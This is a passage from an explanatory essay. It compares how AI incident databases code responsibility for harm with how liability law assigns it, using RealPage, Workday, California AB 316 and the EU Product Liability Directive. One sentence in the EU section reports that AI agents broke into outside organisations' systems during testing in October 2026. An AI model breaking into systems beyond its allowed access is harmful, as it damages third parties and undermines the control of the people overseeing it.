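Language models can similarly flag unclear cases by voting. In *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026), three models independently assigned each of 6,639 incidents to one of 20 security categories or to "out of scope". The dataset records their level of agreement as a measure of confidence, so readers can find the incidents on which the models did not agree. Agreement is weaker evidence if all three models share a bias, such as attributing harm to the software whenever an article mentions a malfunction.

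### Events or allowed answers?

The tracker and the MIT risk repository allow the same three entity values, but "Other" is at 0.8% in the tracker and 21% in the repository. The difference must come from the source material or from how a model and a person apply the same definitions. Published data do not show which. Human coders could test this by recoding a few hundred of the tracker's incidents without seeing the model's answers.

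Changes over time within the tracker are easier to interpret because the same pipeline coded every year's incidents. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *incident timeline*, the shares of incidents coded "Human" and "Intentional" both rose every year from 2021 to 2025. Fraud and scams also made up a growing share, and systems that generate video, voices or images now account for around half of reported incidents. The trend therefore reflects a change in the reported events, though not necessarily in all the harm that AI causes.

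Comparing RiskNet with the tracker is harder because the events, the model and the allowed answers all differ. Some of the difference comes from the events. Both use MIT's list of topics, and cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm make up 18% of RiskNet's incidents but at most 8.5% of the tracker's 988. About two-thirds of RiskNet's event reports come from a commercial collection of Chinese news, which the AIID does not use.

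The same comparison would not work for human and AI causes, because a higher share of "AI" in RiskNet could mean that its news sources report more AI failures, or that its model chooses "AI" when both answers fit. But RiskNet includes about 3,400 event reports from the AIID. Running one model on those incidents twice, first with "Other" allowed and then without it, would show how many codes depend only on the list of answers.

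## What a claimant must prove when many parties contributed

When someone sues over a harm, a judge or jury decides whether a particular defendant must pay. The answer is yes or no, with no "Other" option. But unlike a classifier that has to pick "Human" or "AI", a court doesn't have to attribute the harm to anyone. The claimant must prove several separate things, and if the evidence falls short on any of them, the defendant wins and the person who suffered the loss bears it.

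Most injury claims depend on fault, though some liability rules presume it or do without it. The triage version of the ambulance story, with two more parties added, can show what such a claim involves. A data supplier sold recordings of old emergency calls and mislabelled some of the heart attacks. A developer trained the triage model on them, an ambulance service deployed the model, and a dispatcher accepted the model's low ranking of a call without reading the caller's words. The patient's daughter sues all four. The rules that follow are mainly American and vary between states.

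### From damage to breach

The daughter must first prove damage of a kind the law recognises, and a death qualifies. If the patient had recovered fully despite the delay, the same mistakes might not support a claim. Courts are also reluctant to award compensation when careless conduct costs people money without injuring them or damaging their property, and a general decline in trust or autonomy seldom counts as damage in the legal sense.

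To have standing to sue in US federal court, claimants need a concrete injury of their own that is fairly traceable to the defendant and that a court could remedy. Statutes usually let close relatives sue over a wrongful death. A researcher who proved that the software underrates heart attacks nationwide would have better evidence than the daughter but would lack standing, because the researcher was not injured. The graduates missing from the payroll data may well have an injury, but none of them can trace it to a particular employer.

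The daughter must also identify the defendants. The ambulance service is known, and its contract identifies the developer, but the data supplier's name may appear only in the developer's private records. US courts often let a claimant sue an unnamed "John Doe" at first, if she supplies the real name in time.

The claimant must next prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care. California's general rule, quoted in a California Senate Judiciary Committee bill analysis, makes people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of "ordinary care or skill". The ambulance service and its dispatcher deal with patients directly, although many states restrict claims against public emergency services. The supplier can argue that it owed care to its customer, not to a stranger who phoned for an ambulance years later.

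Even a party with a duty is liable only if it breaches that duty, and a mistake isn't necessarily a breach. The supplier may have mislabelled 1% of its recordings when its competitors mislabel 2%. The developer may have tested the model as thoroughly as anyone in the industry, the ambulance service may have followed expert advice in buying it, and the dispatcher may have had six other calls waiting. If all four took reasonable care, the court would reject the claim against each of them, whereas an MIT coder would classify the case as "Other".

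On each of these points, the daughter has to show that her account is more likely true than not. Suppose the evidence makes it just as likely that an ambulance operator mistyped the address as that a company's speech-recognition software garbled it. Without a special presumption in her favor, she would lose against both the ambulance service and the software company, even if one of them was certainly careless.

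Unlike someone coding a newspaper article, a claimant can demand the defendants' documents once her case is under way, and she may find in them an actor whom no reporter identified. But US courts can dismiss a claim before that stage if the complaint doesn't make it plausible.

### Removing one contribution at a time

To establish factual causation, courts usually ask whether the harm would have happened "but for" the defendant's conduct. The AI Incident Database's editors ask much the same question about the AI system when they decide whether to admit an incident. In the triage case, either a correct ranking or an attentive dispatcher would have saved the patient, so the wrong ranking and the dispatcher's inattention both count as causes under the test. A court can hold two defendants liable for one death, so a mixed actor is no obstacle here.

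The data supplier's contribution is harder to assess. The developer could correct the labels, retrain the model and run the call through it again. But training involves chance, so two models trained on the same corrected recordings might rank the call differently.

The test fails when each of several contributions was enough to cause the harm on its own. Suppose the supplier's map data put the patient's house in the wrong village and, separately, a fault in the developer's software held the call in a queue for twenty minutes. Either error alone would have been fatal. Applied literally, the test clears both companies, because the patient would still have died if only one of the errors had been avoided.

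Courts have long rejected that result. In a 1920 Minnesota case, a fire caused by a railway merged with other fires and burned a man's property. The court allowed the jury to hold the railway liable if its fire was a material or substantial element in the damage, even if the other fires would have caused the same damage without it.

In the traffic jam, no navigation app alone sent enough cars to block the street. If the street blocks at 500 cars and each of the three apps sends 300, any two send enough to block it, so removing any one app would not prevent the jam.

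| What delayed the ambulance | Would removing one contribution have saved the patient? | Result of the "but for" test | How a court might adjust it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong ranking that the dispatcher did not check | Yes, either one | Both are causes | No adjustment needed |
| Wrong map and stuck queue | No | Neither is a cause | Count each, because each was enough |
| 900 cars, 300 from each app | No | No app is a cause | Count each app as part of a group that was enough |

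The last adjustment comes from the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars whose *Restatement* summarises US law. In its example, three people carelessly lean on a car parked at the edge of a mountain, and it rolls over. One person's weight wouldn't have moved the car, but the weight of any two would have. The *Restatement* treats all three people as causes. It excludes trivial contributions, which would protect a driver who was one of 900.

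The daughter would probably still lose against the app companies. A looser test of causation doesn't help a claimant who cannot prove a breach, and the companies, unlike the people leaning on the car, were not careless.

Legal causation, also called proximate cause, limits responsibility for careless conduct that did contribute to a harm. Courts ask whether the harm was the kind of result that made the conduct risky, and whether a later act by someone else was so unexpected that it should relieve the earlier party of responsibility. The supplier would argue that the developer should have checked the labels, and the developer would argue that the dispatcher should have read the screen. Such arguments often fail because other people's carelessness is usually foreseeable, but they give every party an incentive to blame the next one. The OECD's definition of an incident has no comparable limit.

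### From purpose to negligence

Some claims also require the claimant to prove that the defendant had a particular state of mind. The Model Penal Code, an influential template for US criminal law, distinguishes four such states, and civil courts use similar ones.

| Grade | State of mind | In the ambulance stories | Likely MIT intent code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Wants the result | A man clones the dispatcher's voice to delay the ambulance | "Intentional" |
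| Knowledge | Is practically certain of the result | Managers cut the night shift, certain that some callers will wait longer | "Intentional" or "Other" |
| Recklessness | Knows of a serious risk and takes it anyway | Engineers warn that the model misses heart attacks, and the developer sells it unchanged | "Unintentional" or "Other" |
| Negligence | Misses a risk that a reasonable person would notice | Nobody tests the model on heart-attack calls | "Unintentional" |

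Negligence is enough for most injury claims, but fraud requires more. A claimant who wants punitive damages, which go beyond compensation, usually has to prove at least recklessness or something close to it. The MIT codes don't distinguish these levels of fault, so an incident coded "Unintentional" may or may not support a negligence claim.

The MIT coders can also attribute intent to an AI system, but courts cannot. Software is not a legal person, so nobody can sue it or collect damages from it. A company can be responsible for what its employees intend in the course of their work, but courts have not extended that rule to a program's goals. They look instead for a person who wanted the result, expected it or should have foreseen it.

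In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's highest court had to decide whose knowledge mattered after trading software sold cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate. The exchange argued that the seller must have known the buyers were making a mistake. Because software has no knowledge of its own, the judges looked at what the programmer had known and believed.

That approach works when a program follows fixed instructions, as in *Quoine*, but it is harder to apply to software that learns. Navinder Singh Sarao, the trader in the flash-crash case, had asked someone to help him build a program for spoofing, which was good evidence of his intent. If a trading model learned by itself that fake orders were profitable, there might be no such request. Treating the model's goal as its owner's intent would make a careful company liable for a fraud it neither wanted nor knew about. Without that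 rule, though, a less careful company could profit from behaviour it never checked for, unless negligence is enough for the claim.

### California rules out one excuse

Under California's AB 316, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the claimant may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm", according to FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*. The Assembly approved the final version by 78 votes to 0, according to LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025). The bill became law on 13 October 2025 and has applied since 1 January 2026 as section 1714.46 of the Civil Code.

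Coders often enter "AI" as the entity that caused a harm. Defendants in California courts can no longer use that answer as a defense, a prohibition the law firm Baker Botts describes as "narrow but targeted". To establish liability, the daughter would still have to prove duty, breach and causation.

The section explicitly allows evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people or organisations. The triage developer could not argue that the model acted on its own, but it could argue that nobody could have foreseen such a ranking, or that the dispatcher was mainly to blame. The same evidence may support both the barred argument about autonomy and the permitted one about foreseeability. Judges will have to separate the two, and no widely reported ruling seems to have done so yet. The law would not affect the traffic jam case, where the companies' best defence is that they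 took reasonable care.

A claim over one product from one company avoids many of these problems. In 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs the chatbot service Character.AI, in Florida. She also sued its founders and Google. Her 14-year-old son had died by suicide after months of talking to the service's chatbots. A federal judge let most of her claims proceed in May 2025, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026. The two sides disputed causation and the legal status of a chatbot's words, but Garcia had a recognised injury, a record of the conversations and an identifiable company to sue.

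### How RealPage's software set rents

The litigation over RealPage, a Texas company whose software recommends rents, involved far more parties. The renters alleged that landlords were using the software to price more than four million apartments by the end of 2022, and that RealPage's clients included the ten largest apartment managers in the country. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Tennessee summarised these allegations in *In re RealPage* (2023), and had to accept them as true at that stage.

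Landlords gave RealPage confidential data about their own buildings. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), two of RealPage's three products collected rental applications, signed leases, renewal offers and occupancy forecasts from the landlords' management systems. In the newest product, one model predicted how likely a prospective tenant was to apply for an apartment, and two others predicted whether current tenants would renew. The software combined these predictions with other information to recommend a rent. The department alleged that rules called "guardrails" sometimes overrode the models in ways that tended to push rents up.

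A landlord could reject a recommendation, but RealPage discouraged it. Its pricing advisors aimed to have clients accept 80 to 85% of recommendations, and employees who wanted to charge a different rent had to give a business reason. From late 2019, RealPage also tracked which employees asked for exceptions. The renters said RealPage did this because landlords can sustain high rents only if their competitors charge them too. If nine landlords raise their rents and a tenth does not, tenants will go to the tenth.

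### Why the renters needed an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, the main US law against price-fixing, applies only to agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Competitors may watch each other and all charge high prices, as long as each decides independently. This holds for landlords even if their tenants pay the same rent as they would under an agreement.

An agreement lets a court treat the pricing of dozens of landlords as joint conduct. Without an agreement, each landlord set only its own rents, and one landlord charging less might hardly have changed the market. The renters would then have been in the same position as the daughter suing over the traffic jam.

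Every landlord had a contract with RealPage, but those contracts alone did not connect the landlords to each other. Judge Waverly Crenshaw illustrated the problem with the example of a fisherman who supplies five fish markets. Five separate supply contracts are normal business. If the markets also share an understanding that they will all sell his trout at 5% above the market price, they have a "hub and spoke" conspiracy, with the fisherman as the hub and their shared understanding as the rim. RealPage's clients argued that the renters had not described any such understanding among the landlords.

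There was little direct evidence of a rim, meaning an agreement among the landlords themselves. An executive at one landlord had written that the software "helps us to work together", but Crenshaw did not consider this an admission of price-fixing. He also did not accept graphs of rising rents as evidence of a conspiracy, because rents had risen in much the same way before it allegedly began.

Crenshaw gave more weight to a change in the landlords' strategy. Landlords had traditionally cut rents to fill empty apartments. The renters' analysis found that vacancy rates in Atlanta explained 83% of the variation in rents from 2011 to 2016 but only 19% from 2016 to 2022. The most persuasive evidence was the data sharing, because no landlord would benefit from giving confidential prices to a company that advised its competitors unless the competitors did the same. In December 2023 Crenshaw allowed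 the main case to continue.

Crenshaw dismissed a parallel case by renters of student housing. They had also plausibly alleged an agreement, and their analysis of four cities estimated an average overcharge of 10.9% for one month. But Crenshaw had declined to treat the alleged scheme as automatically illegal, so both groups of renters had to show that it could harm competition in particular markets. According to Mondaq (2024), the students had not plausibly alleged that the landlords had enough power in the student housing markets.

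### The same software company in two hotel cases

Hotel guests brought similar claims in Las Vegas and Atlantic City over software from Cendyn. Cendyn bought Rainmaker in 2019, two years after Rainmaker sold one of its rent-pricing products to RealPage.

In August 2025 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the dismissal of the Las Vegas hotel guests' case. Inside Class Actions (2025) explains that the hotels had not agreed with one another or promised Cendyn to follow its recommendations, so their software licences left them free to set their own prices. Morrison Foerster's *Algorithmic "Collusion" Theories* (2025) describes the missing element as a causal link between the licence agreements and a restraint of trade. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in April 2026.

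Three months later, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit revived the Atlantic City case, *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc.* (2026). The guests alleged that the hotels followed Cendyn's recommendations 90% of the time. Between 2017 and 2019, the hotels' occupancy fell 8% while their room revenue rose about 22%. Casino hotels have a particular reason to fill their rooms, because guests also gamble. Apart from collusion, the judges could think of no explanation for keeping prices high as rooms emptied.

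The lower court had faulted the guests for not showing how the software pooled the hotels' data. The appeals court replied that outsiders could hardly explain a company's private software before they had access to its documents. The ruling makes it easier to bring a claim when important facts are hidden, though the guests will need stronger evidence later.

The International Center for Law & Economics, a research group supporting the hotels, asked whether petrol stations would break the law by using spreadsheets with the same pricing formula. The judges thought this would be legal because the stations would not be exchanging confidential data or relying on each other to keep prices high.

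The different results in the two cities do not prove that one group of hotels colluded and the other did not. In Las Vegas, the trial judge had found it unclear whether the recommendations drew on competitors' confidential data. The Atlantic City complaint alleged in detail that they did. At this early stage, a case depends heavily on how the lawyers describe it, much as an MIT code depends on the wording of a document.

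### How the rent cases ended

The renters' class action never produced a finding about who was right. According to Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, the official settlement website, dozens of landlords and property managers agreed to pay $359.9 million while denying wrongdoing. RealPage is not on the list of companies that settled. Strupp (2026), in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*, reports that the court approved the settlements in October 2026 and permanently dismissed the claims against the companies that settled. Divided among four million apartments, the money comes to about $90 per apartment for the seven years, before legal fees.

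The Justice Department sued RealPage separately in August 2024 and later added six property managers. Clifford Chance (2024) suggests that the Tennessee ruling may have influenced the department's approach. The department concentrated on agreements to share information, which the software contracts made easier to prove, rather than alleging an agreement to fix rents. It also alleged that landlords had agreed to use software designed to align their prices.

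That case against RealPage also ended in a settlement, which a judge approved in May 2026 (MLex, *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval*, 2026). RealPage paid no damages and admitted no wrongdoing, as Fortune (2025) reported when the parties announced the deal. With limited exceptions, its software may no longer use competing landlords' confidential data to calculate a rent. RealPage may train its models on such data only if it is at least a year old and does not come from active leases. Landlords must be free to reject recommendations, and a monitor will check compliance for three years.

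Several states were still arguing in September 2026 that the federal settlement had not ended their own case against RealPage, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*. Courthouse News reported that Greystar, which manages more than 820,000 apartments, had agreed to pay nine states $7 million. LivCor, a Blackstone subsidiary, agreed to pay the same amount, according to Law360's *Blackstone's LivCor Cuts $7M Rent-Fixing Deal With 9 States*.

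Legislators have also reduced the need to prove a traditional agreement. In 2024, San Francisco banned rent-setting software that uses competitors' confidential data, and Philadelphia soon did the same. A New York law of October 2025 prohibits landlords from setting rents with software that coordinates prices among them, if they do so knowingly or with reckless disregard. Under that law, a court can ask what each landlord knew instead of whether the landlords had a common understanding.

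California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, prohibits businesses in any industry from using a shared pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy or coercing others to adopt its recommended prices. Claimants under the state's antitrust law also no longer have to allege in their complaint facts that tend to rule out the possibility that the defendants acted independently.

### What a dismissal records

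Dismissal is the law's closest equivalent to a residual category. A court may dismiss a claim because the damage doesn't count, the wrong person brought it, the defendant had no duty or the complaint didn't plausibly identify a cause. The judge usually explains which reason applied, so a dismissal can be more informative than an "Other" code. But a researcher who counts only outcomes would group the student renters, who may have paid too much, with claimants who suffered no harm. Settlements are less informative than dismissals, because they can end a case without any finding about the cause.

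Many harms never reach court. To sue over the traffic jam, the daughter would need a lawyer willing to obtain routing data from three companies and pay experts to analyse it, with little chance of proving that any company was careless. If no lawyer takes the case, the harm won't appear in court records.

Every successful fault-based claim identifies at least one party at fault. A database of such judgments would therefore have no cases in the residual category for responsible party, even if nobody was at fault in half of all AI harms. Editors of the AI Incident Database also attach court filings to its records, so a harm that nobody can sue over has one less way of entering the database.

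## Liability rules that do not need an identified wrongdoer

In an ordinary claim, the daughter of the patient who died would have to prove that a particular person or company was careless and that the carelessness contributed to the death. Some rules relax one of those requirements. Under strict liability, she would not have to prove carelessness. Other rules let people win without knowing which of several companies made the product that injured them, or without proving that anyone meant to discriminate. Each rule still requires proof of something, which determines the harms it covers.

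### Software as a product

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), is the broadest new rule and takes effect within days. It makes manufacturers pay for injuries that their defective products cause, whether or not they were careless. It replaces a 1985 directive and covers products that reach the EU market after 8 December 2026. The original text said "after 9 December", but the old rules cover only products sold before that date, so neither directive would have covered a product launched on the 9th. The EU corrected the mistake in May 2026.

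The directive counts software as a product. According to DataGuidance's *EU*, one of the directive's recitals treats the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer. Free and open-source software is exempt if nobody develops or supplies it commercially.

If the triage version of the ambulance story happened in an EU country, the daughter could sue the software's developer without showing that it had tested the model badly. She would instead have to show that the software was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. A court would consider how people could be expected to use the software and whether it keeps learning after release. The software would not be defective just because a better product exists. If the software misses one heart attack in a thousand and human dispatchers miss five, a court might decide that it was safe enough, and the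 daughter would lose.

The company that supplied the mislabelled recordings might also be liable. Makers of defective components are liable, and a component can be intangible, but the definition of a component does not mention training data. The ambulance service only bought the software, so any claim against it would depend on ordinary national law.

The directive deals well with mixed actors. The dispatcher's mistake does not reduce what the developer owes, because only the injured person's own fault can reduce the compensation. If the developer and the data supplier are both liable for a loss of €600,000, the daughter can collect the full amount from either one. The company that pays can then seek a contribution from the other. If the supplier is bankrupt, the developer bears the loss.

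The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive has a rule for some unstated actors. If a claimant cannot identify a manufacturer, importer or similar company in the EU, she can ask the shop or other distributor that sold the product to name one, or to name its own supplier. A distributor that does neither within a month becomes liable itself. Newspapers face no similar liability for leaving out a company's name.

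### Evidence and presumptions

Claimants must still prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. For software, the defendant usually holds the evidence. Once a claimant presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. In some situations, the court must also presume part of her case.

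| What the claimant can show | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The defendant did not disclose the evidence it had to | Defect |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | Defect |
| An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage | Defect |
| The product is defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | Causal link |
| Proof is excessively difficult, for example because of technical complexity, and a defect or causal link is likely | Defect, causal link or both |

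The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions. The developer might produce logs showing that its model ranked the call correctly and that the dispatcher changed the ranking.

The last presumption matters most for AI and is the least certain. In many European countries, judges must be nearly convinced of a fact, so letting them accept that it is "likely" would help claimants considerably. This may change little in Ireland, where claimants need only show that something is more likely than not. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey of national legislation, notes that Finland and Sweden have proposed conditions that are easier to meet than "excessive difficulties", and that courts may have to decide whether the directive allows this. The European Justice Forum, a business group, has asked the Commission for guidance on the presumptions, according to Faegre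 Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive*.

Manufacturers also keep a defence if they can prove that scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. An AI developer might argue this about a model whose behaviour nobody yet knows how to predict. Finland will continue to exclude this defence, while Germany keeps it for most products. Manufacturers usually have another defence if the defect probably arose after the product's release, unless it came from software or a missing safety update under their control.

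### Which damage counts, and where

The directive compensates only people, not companies, and only for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that is not purely for professional use, and the loss or corruption of private data. It does not cover the loss of a job opportunity because of biased software, or a newspaper's loss of readers after a search engine changes its algorithm.

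The patient in the traffic jam suffered a covered harm, but the daughter would struggle to find a defect because each navigation app gave drivers a quick and legal route. Courts can consider how a product foreseeably interacts with other products that people use with it, but rival apps on other drivers' phones hardly fit that description. Joint liability would not help, because it applies only to companies that are each already liable.

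EU countries must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and many will be late. By late summer, Reed Smith counted three that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with draft laws and seven at an early stage. It found no public progress in the other five, including Spain and Portugal. The German parliament scheduled its vote for 8 October (Hausding, 2026, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*) and passed the law that month (Nicolas, 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*). The Austrian government had not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*).

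These delays matter because claimants generally cannot enforce an EU directive directly against a private company. An Austrian injured by software in January may have to rely on the older law, which judges would try to interpret in line with the new directive.

The directive also requires member states to publish final judgments from their appeal courts and the Commission to collect them in a public database. Researchers will be able to see how often claimants succeeded only because of a presumption, which no incident database records. The database will not include settlements or cases that end in a lower court.

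### The directive that the Commission withdrew

In September 2022, the Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive, a companion law for fault-based claims that would have covered some of the damage that product liability leaves out. It would have let courts order AI providers to disclose evidence and, under certain conditions, presume a causal link, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission announced work programme including withdrawal of Artificial Intelligence liability directive*.

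If an employer ignored its duty to monitor a recruitment program and the program rejected a qualified woman, she would still have had to prove under the proposal that the employer broke its duty and that the rejection caused her loss. But the court would have presumed that the lack of monitoring influenced the program's output if that was reasonably likely. This link is the hardest part for an outsider to prove. Silicon Republic's *EU withdraws its AI Liability Directive* also gives recruitment as an example of a claim the law would have simplified. The proposal could have helped the ambulance patient's daughter in a claim against the ambulance service. It would not have helped in the traffic jam case, where nobody was at fault.

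The Commission announced on 11 February 2025 that it planned to withdraw the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement". Bird & Bird's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn* notes that it had sent lawmakers an updated version only the previous July. The announcement came soon after US Vice President JD Vance criticised European regulation at a summit in Paris. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) says American opposition may have played a part, but that the proposal was already in trouble. Kroet's *EU Commission confirms ditching of AI liability and patents proposals* (2025) reports that the Commission formally withdrew the proposal despite resistance from some lawmakers and governments.

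Reed Smith's *The EU legislative machine pulls back* argued that ordinary civil law and the revised product rules should suffice without the AI Liability Directive. The law firm Wiggin quotes Axel Voss, the centre-right member of the European Parliament who led work on the directive, accusing the Commission of choosing a "Wild West approach that only benefits Big Tech" by withdrawing it.

The argument resumed in October 2026, after AI agents broke into outside organisations' systems during testing. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) links these incidents to the renewed calls for liability rules. In a parliamentary debate on 22 October, Commissioner Jozef Síkela blamed the withdrawal on "a big reluctance by the Council", which represents national governments. *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) also reports that Brando Benifei,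 a lead negotiator of the EU AI Act, had argued in an interview a few days earlier that fines under the Act can punish a company without compensating its victims.

Kim van Sparrentak, a Green MEP, compared harmful AI to an exploding phone charger, for which everyone expects the manufacturer to pay. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, contrasts this with the view of Arba Kokalari, a centre-right MEP, that the AI Act is already a full rulebook. The charger doesn't illustrate the gap in liability well, because the revised product rules will treat defective software that injures someone in much the same way. The gap is in claims against organisations that use AI badly, and in losses such as a missed job.

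### Discrimination without intent

Under the long-standing American doctrine of disparate impact, a hiring or other employment practice can be unlawful if it puts a protected group at a disadvantage, even if nobody intended that. The claimant must identify the practice and show the disparity, usually with statistics. The employer can defend itself by showing that the practice is necessary for the job or, in age cases, that it rests on a reasonable factor other than age.

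Suppose a screening program recommends 300 of every 1,000 applicants under 40 but 180 of every 1,000 older ones. If the two groups are equally qualified, 120 of every 1,000 older applicants have missed out. Nobody can tell which of the 820 rejected applicants they are, and perhaps nobody knew the program was doing this. A coder would probably enter "AI" and "Unintentional", as the MIT team did for most risks about unfair discrimination. The older applicants' claim requires a defendant but no finding about intent.

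*Mobley v. Workday* tests who that defendant can be. Workday sells software that employers use to screen applicants. Derek Mobley sued in 2023, alleging that it had screened him out of jobs because of his age, race and disability. Workday replied that employers made the hiring decisions. In 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination but let him argue that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, which would make the company liable under the same discrimination laws as the employers.

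In May 2025 Lin allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action, which other applicants aged 40 or over can join. Workday objected that its tools worked differently for different employers. According to Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025), she found that Mobley had adequately alleged a single policy of using Workday's system to score, sort, rank or screen people. She described the shared injury as losing the chance to compete "on equal footing", so members of the group did not have to show they would have got a particular job.

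Workday also speculated that the group might include hundreds of millions of people. In the order in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2025), Lin answered that if the evidence shows widespread discrimination, its scale is no reason to leave the people affected uninformed. The ruling is preliminary. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that Workday can argue again, after both sides have exchanged evidence, that the applicants' situations are too different.

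If Lin's reasoning is upheld, courts can treat thousands of separate rejections by many employers as the effect of one practice. The renters who sued over RealPage's software had to show an agreement among landlords to achieve something similar, while Mobley has to show only a shared tool and a measurable disparity. If each employer had built its own slightly biased program, he would have had to sue them one at a time.

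On 23 April 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces employment discrimination law, to stop using the doctrine. The EEOC had supported Mobley's case and cited its own guidance on biased hiring software, but it later deleted that guidance.

An executive order cannot repeal a statute, so applicants can still sue. Fisher Phillips' *Discrimination Lawsuit Over Workday's AI Hiring Tools Can Proceed as Class Action* predicted fewer federal cases and more from states and private claimants. The change matters most for disparities that nobody has noticed, because an agency can investigate a company's records while rejected applicants see only their own rejection.

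Workday also argued in court in January 2026 that the federal age discrimination law protects only employees, not job applicants, from disparate impact. HR Dive reports that two federal appeals courts have taken that view. AARP, which represents older Americans, supported the disparate impact theory in the case, according to Law360's *AARP Backs Disparate Impact Theory In AI Hiring Bias Suit*. In June 2026, Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* reported that Workday must also answer claims under California law. Those claims would not depend on how courts read the federal statute.

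### Dividing damages by market share

Sometimes a claimant can prove that a product injured her but not which company made it. From the 1940s, American doctors prescribed a synthetic hormone called DES to prevent miscarriages. Some of the daughters of women who took it developed cancer and other conditions many years later. About 200 companies had made the drug from the same formula, and by then few families or pharmacies could say whose pills the mother had taken.

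In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), California's Supreme Court let one of those daughters sue several manufacturers together. She had to sue companies that together held a substantial share of the market. If she proved the rest of her claim, each company would pay a share of her damages equal to its share of the market, unless it showed that it had not made the pills her mother took. The court later added that the companies in the case do not have to cover the shares of companies outside it.

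Suppose 1,000 women each suffer $1 million in damage and sue three companies.

| Company | Market share | Pays each woman | Pays in total | Injuries its pills probably caused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | $400,000 | $400 million | 400 |
| B | 25% | $250,000 | $250 million | 250 |
| C | 15% | $150,000 | $150 million | 150 |
| Others, not in court | 20% | $0 | $0 | 200 |

Company A pays part of the damages of 600 women it never harmed, and it pays the 400 women it did harm less than their full damages. Its total payments still match the harm its pills probably caused. Each woman receives $800,000 and doesn't recover the rest of her damages because some manufacturers no longer exist.

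Under the rule in *Sindell*, a plaintiff does not have to prove which company caused the injury, but there must still be a wrongful product, a group of companies that made it, and a known link between the product and the injury. The rule is fair only if every unit carried about the same risk, and American courts have seldom applied it beyond DES. It could suit AI if several vendors sold copies of the same faulty speech-recognition model and nobody had recorded which copy garbled an address. For coding purposes, the actor in *Sindell* was unstated, because one manufacturer had made each pill and a surviving pharmacy record would have identified it.

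### When science cannot identify the cause

In *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002), workers had developed mesothelioma, a fatal cancer, after several employers, all known, carelessly exposed them to asbestos dust. Medical science could not establish which exposure had started the disease. Under the usual test, no employer would have been liable, because each could argue that another's asbestos was the cause. The House of Lords, then the United Kingdom's highest court, held that a careless employer was liable if it had materially increased the worker's risk.

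In 2006 the House of Lords decided that each employer should pay in proportion to the risk it had created. If a worker had similar exposure for ten years at one firm, six at another and four at a third, and damages were £200,000, the firms would owe £100,000, £60,000 and £40,000. If the second firm had gone bankrupt, the worker's family would lose £60,000. Parliament reversed the decision for mesothelioma within months, so the family can now recover the full £200,000 from any of the firms.

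The rule can make a defendant pay for a harm it probably did not cause. In a 2011 case, an employer had to pay in full for an office worker's cancer, although asbestos from its factory had raised her risk by 18% above the risk from asbestos in the ordinary environment. At that rate, about 100 of every 118 such cancers would come from the background and 18 from the factory, so the chance that the factory caused hers was about 15%.

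English judges have kept the *Fairchild* exception narrow. It has mostly applied to asbestos, where every possible source does harm in the same way. In an earlier case, a premature baby lost his sight after doctors gave him too much oxygen, but four other conditions could have caused the blindness. The House of Lords held that the added risk was not enough. The newspaper version of the ambulance story looks more like that case, because a mistyped address and a faulty speech model are different kinds of cause. *Fairchild* would not help with the traffic jam either, because it still requires a breach of duty.

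### Funds and insurance

A compensation fund can pay injured people without a defendant. New Zealand has paid people injured in accidents from a public scheme since 1974, regardless of fault, and in return they can't sue for compensation. The United States has a narrower fund for vaccine injuries. A tax on each dose pays for it, at 75 cents for each disease the vaccine prevents. Claimants don't have to prove that the vaccine caused their injury if the injury and its timing match an official table.

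No-fault compensation schemes don't require a finding of who did wrong, but someone must still decide which injuries qualify, and that can be just as hard. New Zealand's scheme, for example, covers accidents but not most illnesses. If a patient dies of a heart attack while an ambulance is stuck in traffic, it can be hard to decide whether to attribute the death to the illness, the delay, or both.

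The Product Liability Directive permits something similar on a small scale. If nobody can be held liable, or the liable companies are insolvent or have disappeared, a country may pay victims from a national scheme, preferably one that does not use public money. But the scheme covers only damage from defective products, so it would not help victims when there was no defect.

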